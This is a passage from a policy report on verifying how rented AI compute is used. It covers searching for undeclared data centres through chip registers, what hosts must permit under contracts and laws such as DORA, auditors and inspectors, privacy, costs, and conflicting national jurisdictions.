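| FlexHEG processor and sealed case | Design, with a prototype that measures power |
| Confidential computing in AI chips | On sale, but doubtful against a government |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise calls FlexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler licensing schemes at the same time.

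### Looking for undeclared data centres

Taps and sealed cases can monitor only machines that the verifier has found or that were fitted with them before disappearing. Scher and Thiergart recommend finding the rest by tracking AI chips instead of searching for buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips, and a developer could spread one training run across several small sites. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips.

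Scher and Thiergart think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. At the invented cluster's power use per chip, a 50,000-chip site would draw about 66 megawatts. The invented cluster has 4,096 chips and draws only 5.4 megawatts, so it would be much easier to hide.

Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Suppose a register lists a million chips, and 4,096 of them are in a secret data centre. An inspector who demanded to see 730 chips chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the hidden ones. The demand has to come at short notice, so that the owner has no time to bring hidden chips back from the secret site. The register also has to be complete. That is feasible for new chips, but companies had already sold millions before anyone kept a central list.

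Other evidence can narrow the search. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat, suppliers can report unusual orders for data-centre equipment, and inspectors can compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues treat these methods as supplements because a determined government could evade each of them. However, evading one method can create another risk of detection. An underwater data centre would be hard to see from above, but few companies know how to build one, and any of their employees could reveal the project.

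Small gaps in the chip count matter. If a register covered 4 million H100s and inspectors could account for 99.5 per cent of them, 20,000 would be unaccounted for. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days.

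## What the host must allow, and at what cost

A host can refuse almost every check described so far. It does not have to hand over its logs, let in an inspector or accept a meter on its cables unless a contract, law or licence requires it to.

### Contracts, laws and licences

Large customers already obtain some of these rights by contract. NVIDIA requires hosts that sell it capacity to report a severe or confirmed security breach within 24 hours and any other security incident within 72. They must also support a joint investigation and define their measurements so that both sides can calculate the same result. Such an agreed method could prevent many disputes about chip-hours. But a regulator is not a party to these contracts, so it needs its own agreement with the host or a law that gives it access.

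The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. One required clause, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the customer, its regulator and any third party the customer appoints "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit".

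DORA also gives EU supervisors direct powers over the most important suppliers. They chose 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* adds that the list includes the data-centre operators Equinix and Colt. Supervisors can demand documents, copy records, and enter and seal premises. They normally give notice, unless doing so would defeat the inspection. They cannot use these powers to find out whether a customer trained an AI model, because DORA exists to keep financial services running. But DORA does show that large hosts can operate under a law that grants such powers.

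The penalties are fairly mild. A supervisor must wait at least 30 days before fining a host that refuses to cooperate. It can then fine the host up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for at most six months. A host with a turnover of €1 billion a year would pay no more than about €5 million, which might not deter it from hiding a valuable training run. As a last resort, financial regulators can order banks to stop using the host, which could cost it far more.

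Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could license hosts, as they license operators of critical infrastructure, and carry out spot checks. The United States briefly had something similar. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a single authorisation that let approved companies build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to report to BIS and keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The November 2026 rule abolished the programme, according to Holland & Knight. But withdrawing a licence punishes all of a host's customers, so a regulator that licenses hosts also needs milder penalties, such as a ban on adding chips.

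#### Terms for the example rental

The table lists suggested terms for the hypothetical case. The deadlines are shorter than DORA's because a 60-day deadline would take up two thirds of the rental period.

| Duty | Existing model | Possible term for the 4,096 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records | US export regulations: five years | The periods in the data request, with hourly hashes sent to the verifier |
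| Give notice of changes | DORA: the contract covers changes of location | 14 days' notice of planned maintenance, server moves and new subcontractors |
| Allow inspection | DORA: entry, copying of records and sealing of premises | One announced visit and one at 24 hours' notice |
| Allow installation of equipment | Not among DORA's inspection powers | The verifier fits sealed meters before handover |
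| Preserve evidence | NVIDIA: at least 12 months for security incidents | No deletion of relevant records while a question is open |
| Pass duties to resellers | DORA: the contract sets conditions for subcontracting | Every reseller accepts the same terms and answers the verifier directly |
| Answer discrepancies | DORA: 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain a refusal | Raw records within 3 days and an explanation within 14 |

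The contract should say what happens when the host misses a deadline. Suppose the log shows 40 servers idle for a week, but a meter shows them working. If the host gives no explanation within 14 days, the verifier could add all 53,760 chip-hours to the unexplained total. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP. If the host still gave no explanation, the verifier would gain the right to inspect the servers in person.

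### Three levels of access

| Level | What the host allows | What the verifier can establish in the invented case | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | Identity, inventory and usage records, which the verifier compares with suppliers' records | Who rented the chips, and that no run on them reached 10²⁶ FLOP | Whether a run passed 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Remote attestation and readings | Signed evidence from the chips, continuous readings and protected re-runs of sampled work | That the chips are genuine, that servers loaded the declared model, and that a large training run is unlikely | Work on servers that the host left out, or whose readings it falsified |
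| Physical access | Inspection of chips and cables, with the verifier's own meters and, eventually, network taps | That idle servers were idle, and that little capacity was left for undeclared work | Small hidden jobs, and work at other sites |

All of these findings assume that the evidence is honest, and the host has fewer ways to falsify it at each higher level.

Records are cheap to store. The main expense is probably the staff who prepare them and answer questions. There appears to be no published estimate of this staff cost.

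Remote checks also need the customer's help, because the customer controls the model and often the operating system. For H100s, the host and customer would have to set up confidential virtual machines, which slow some jobs down.

To give the verifier physical access, the host has to take servers out of use while the verifier works on them. If fitting a meter took an hour per server, the customer would lose 4,096 chip-hours, or 0.05 per cent of the rental. Recording all the network traffic would require about €230,000 worth of hard drives and a gateway, which has no price yet because nobody has built one.

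Inspectors may also see equipment that belongs to the host's other customers. One person who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, called DORA's "unrestricted rights" wording "very troublesome". But DORA lets the parties agree on another form of assurance when access would affect other clients' rights. In the hypothetical case, a neutral auditor could inspect the other customers' servers and tell the verifier only whether any of them were connected to the 512. If those servers were left out of the inspection, the host could hide a training run on them.

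A verifier that trusts the host could start with records. These would not be enough to verify the customer's claim that it trained only small models, so the verifier would also need remote readings. If the host has a strong reason to protect the customer, the verifier should insist on physical access.

### Hosts with a stake in the result

A host that develops its own models may have no outside customer to check. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. It would have to treat its model developers as a customer and keep the same records on them as it would on any other. Those records need outside inspection, since the people who keep them and the people who train the models work for the same company.

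The same host may rent chips to competing developers, and detailed readings could show it how efficiently a rival trains its models. The contract could restrict those readings to staff who do not work on models, or require the servers to encrypt them so that only the verifier can read them.

A host that has invested in its customer stands to profit if the customer's model succeeds, so it should disclose any shares, loans or free computing it has given the customer. Heim and colleagues also recommend whistleblower schemes and rules to keep hosts sufficiently independent of their customers. They suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest reasons to collude.

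A host can be just as reluctant to report a customer it merely depends on. If the 4,096 chips were 51 per cent of the host's capacity, losing the customer might cost it half its income, so the host should not have to decide whether the customer's behaviour is suspicious. It could send the verifier a fixed set of records every month and leave any decision about suspending the customer to the regulator.

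Internal controls help against a dishonest employee but not against dishonest managers. NVIDIA requires two authorised people to approve high-risk actions on a host's systems, and both can work for the host. The contract could make the verifier one of the two approvers for changes to meters or logging software.

### Self-reports, paid auditors and public inspectors

Self-reporting, which NVIDIA uses for some of its requirements, is the cheapest way to collect evidence. It works best when the verifier can compare the report with records from a company that has no reason to support the host's account, such as the chip maker. Without that comparison, the verifier can't tell an honest report from a carefully falsified one.

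A paid auditor adds an outside check, but its value depends on what the auditor examines. NVIDIA requires hosts to have a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses security and other controls. It accepts the lighter version, which covers the design of the controls on a single date and does not test how they worked over several months. Such a report could confirm that the host has a sensible procedure for logging jobs, but not whether server 216 was idle on day 12.

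The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for auditors to check that the audit process is independent and follow up a sample of earlier problems, and for extra audits after significant changes. They give no figures on how often such audits uncover false records. An auditor who wants the host's business next year has a reason not to look too hard. The verifier can weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor and the sample while the host pays.

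DORA uses a similar arrangement for public inspection. EU and national authorities supply the inspectors, and the hosts pay fees that cover the whole cost of oversight. It is too early to judge the results, because ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) still described the three authorities' examinations as "upcoming".

Public inspectors can compel answers, which makes them the best choice when the host is under suspicion. But governments would need specialists who understand AI clusters, and few regulators can station such people at every large host. A sensible scheme would collect self-reports from all its hosts, have auditors check a random sample, and send inspectors when the records conflict. DORA already lets supervisors take existing audit reports into account, so a host would not always have to repeat an examination.

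### Privacy and trade secrets

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has made a detailed case against broad customer checks on AI services, under which a developer might have to ask a business what share of its accounts will do cybersecurity work and then keep that business's logs. Cato argues that criminals would lie or go elsewhere, while honest researchers would stop asking sensitive questions. Hackers who obtained the logs would also learn which companies were testing which systems for weaknesses.

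Cato supports its argument with figures from the US, where banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. It puts the cost of the wider reporting regime at $59 billion in one year. Banks filed 28 million reports on their customers, which led to 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about one for every 102,000 reports. The comparison probably understates the reports' value because it leaves out investigations by other agencies, but it is still a good warning against collecting more reports than anyone can read.

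Concerns about vague definitions and privacy apply much less to rented compute. A threshold of 4,096 chips is clear, whereas "cyber-related activity" is hard to define. A record of chip-hours also reveals far less about a person's thoughts than a record of their chatbot questions. This privacy advantage shrinks when the verifier re-runs samples of inference, because the samples contain users' requests.

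A customer can split work between hosts to stay below a threshold, just as bank customers split deposits. A central database of large training runs would be a tempting target for spies, and detailed power readings could expose a developer's methods. The verifier can reduce that risk by leaving the readings with the host and keeping only their hashes until it needs to check something.

Heim and colleagues respond to privacy objections by proposing to limit the checks to very large users and to data about the work, such as its size and timing, rather than its content. They also suggest that hosts alert the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would affect few companies, because a run of that size takes tens of thousands of chips. Cato accepts customer checks in narrow cases, such as early access to the most capable models, so the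 two positions partly overlap.

This reply is weaker when thresholds are low. The US remote-access rule starts at only 758 H100s, and a scheme to catch customers who split their training runs also needs low thresholds. A regulator who wants to prevent evasion must therefore accept some of the burden that Cato describes. The verifier also cannot tell from size and timing data which model a customer served, so it may eventually need protected access to the content.

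#### What the law and existing contracts restrict

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. Chip-hours and the power use of a whole server will normally fall outside it, but directors' names, login records and users' requests often fall within it. Heim and colleagues stress that hosts need a solid legal basis for each use of personal data. A host that collected login times for security cannot pass them to a verifier without a legal basis for doing so. An EU law requiring hosts to share those records could provide one, but a foreign government's order would not normally be enough by itself.

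Contracts also limit what hosts can do, since hosts generally promise not to open customers' data without permission. Heim and colleagues recommend that terms of service explain how the host will collect, store and use readings from the machines. Contracts further down the chain may also need changes, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in discussing the US rule.

In the invented case, the customer may have promised its users that nobody else would see their text. If it asked some users for permission to re-run their requests, it would know which requests the verifier might choose, and could process those honestly and fake the rest. Re-running a random sample inside a trusted execution environment that outputs only a pass or fail would protect users better, and the customer wouldn't know in advance which requests might be checked. The users' contracts would still have to allow it.

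### Who pays

If hosts pay for verification, they will probably pass much of the cost on to customers. DORA sets its oversight fees in proportion to turnover, which protects smaller suppliers. But a host also needs its own lawyers, record-keepers and security staff, and those costs do not shrink in proportion to its size. Suppose they were €500,000 a year for every host. A host with 4,096 chips would pay about €122 per chip each year, while one with 100,000 chips would pay €5.

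Heim and colleagues worry that such burdens could concentrate the market among the largest cloud companies. They propose clear rules, open-source tools and help from standards agencies. Small hosts could also share an auditor. DORA similarly allows several financial firms to run a joint security test of a shared supplier.

The US rule exempts recipients with US headquarters from needing a licence, which gives some large companies a further advantage, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they must report every month. A Malaysian host that competes with them must get a licence before it can receive the chips. That difference could matter more than the cost of record-keeping, because a small host that waits months for its chips may lose its customers.

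### Conflicting governments and customers who leave

A host with servers in several countries can receive conflicting legal orders. Suppose the host in the hypothetical case is American, its servers are in the Netherlands, and its customer is Dutch. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that US companies store abroad, while EU law may forbid the host from sending personal data out of Europe. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements for transferring personal data to the United States, so a verification scheme built on a similar agreement could lose its legal basis.

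Foreign customers may also fear that a government will use verification as cover for spying. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges companies to assist the state, and a US order that required Microsoft to give access to more than 42,000 accounts in 2022. Confidential computing offers some protection, because a host can't hand over data it is unable to read.

For allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that a host report to the government of the customer's home country, which would share some information with the United States. In the example, the host would send its records to a Dutch authority, which could tell its American counterpart that the rental had passed the check but withhold the names of the customer's staff. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept such assurances from each other.

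Inspections abroad are harder still. Under DORA, EU supervisors can inspect a site outside the EU only if the host consents and the local authority raises no objection. Even then, they lose the power to seal premises, summon the host's representatives or request records of data traffic. If the 512 servers were in Malaysia, a law with the same limits would let the host keep inspectors out by refusing consent. The verifier could avoid this by writing consent into the original contract and making a later refusal a breach.

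Customers who dislike these conditions can rent from a host in a country without them. Heim and colleagues call this a serious risk if one country acts alone, but say research is needed on how readily customers would move. Moving is easier for a company that needs chips for a few weeks than for one that serves users around the clock and stores petabytes of data with its host.

Governments can make moving less attractive by supplying advanced chips only to countries that enforce similar rules. Heim and colleagues compare this with requiring countries to meet anti-money-laundering standards to keep full access to US banks. The American remote-access rule already works partly this way, because it applies to US-controlled chips in any foreign data centre. The approach depends on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in chips, and Heim and colleagues warn that it could also weaken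 the American chip industry, which provides the leverage.
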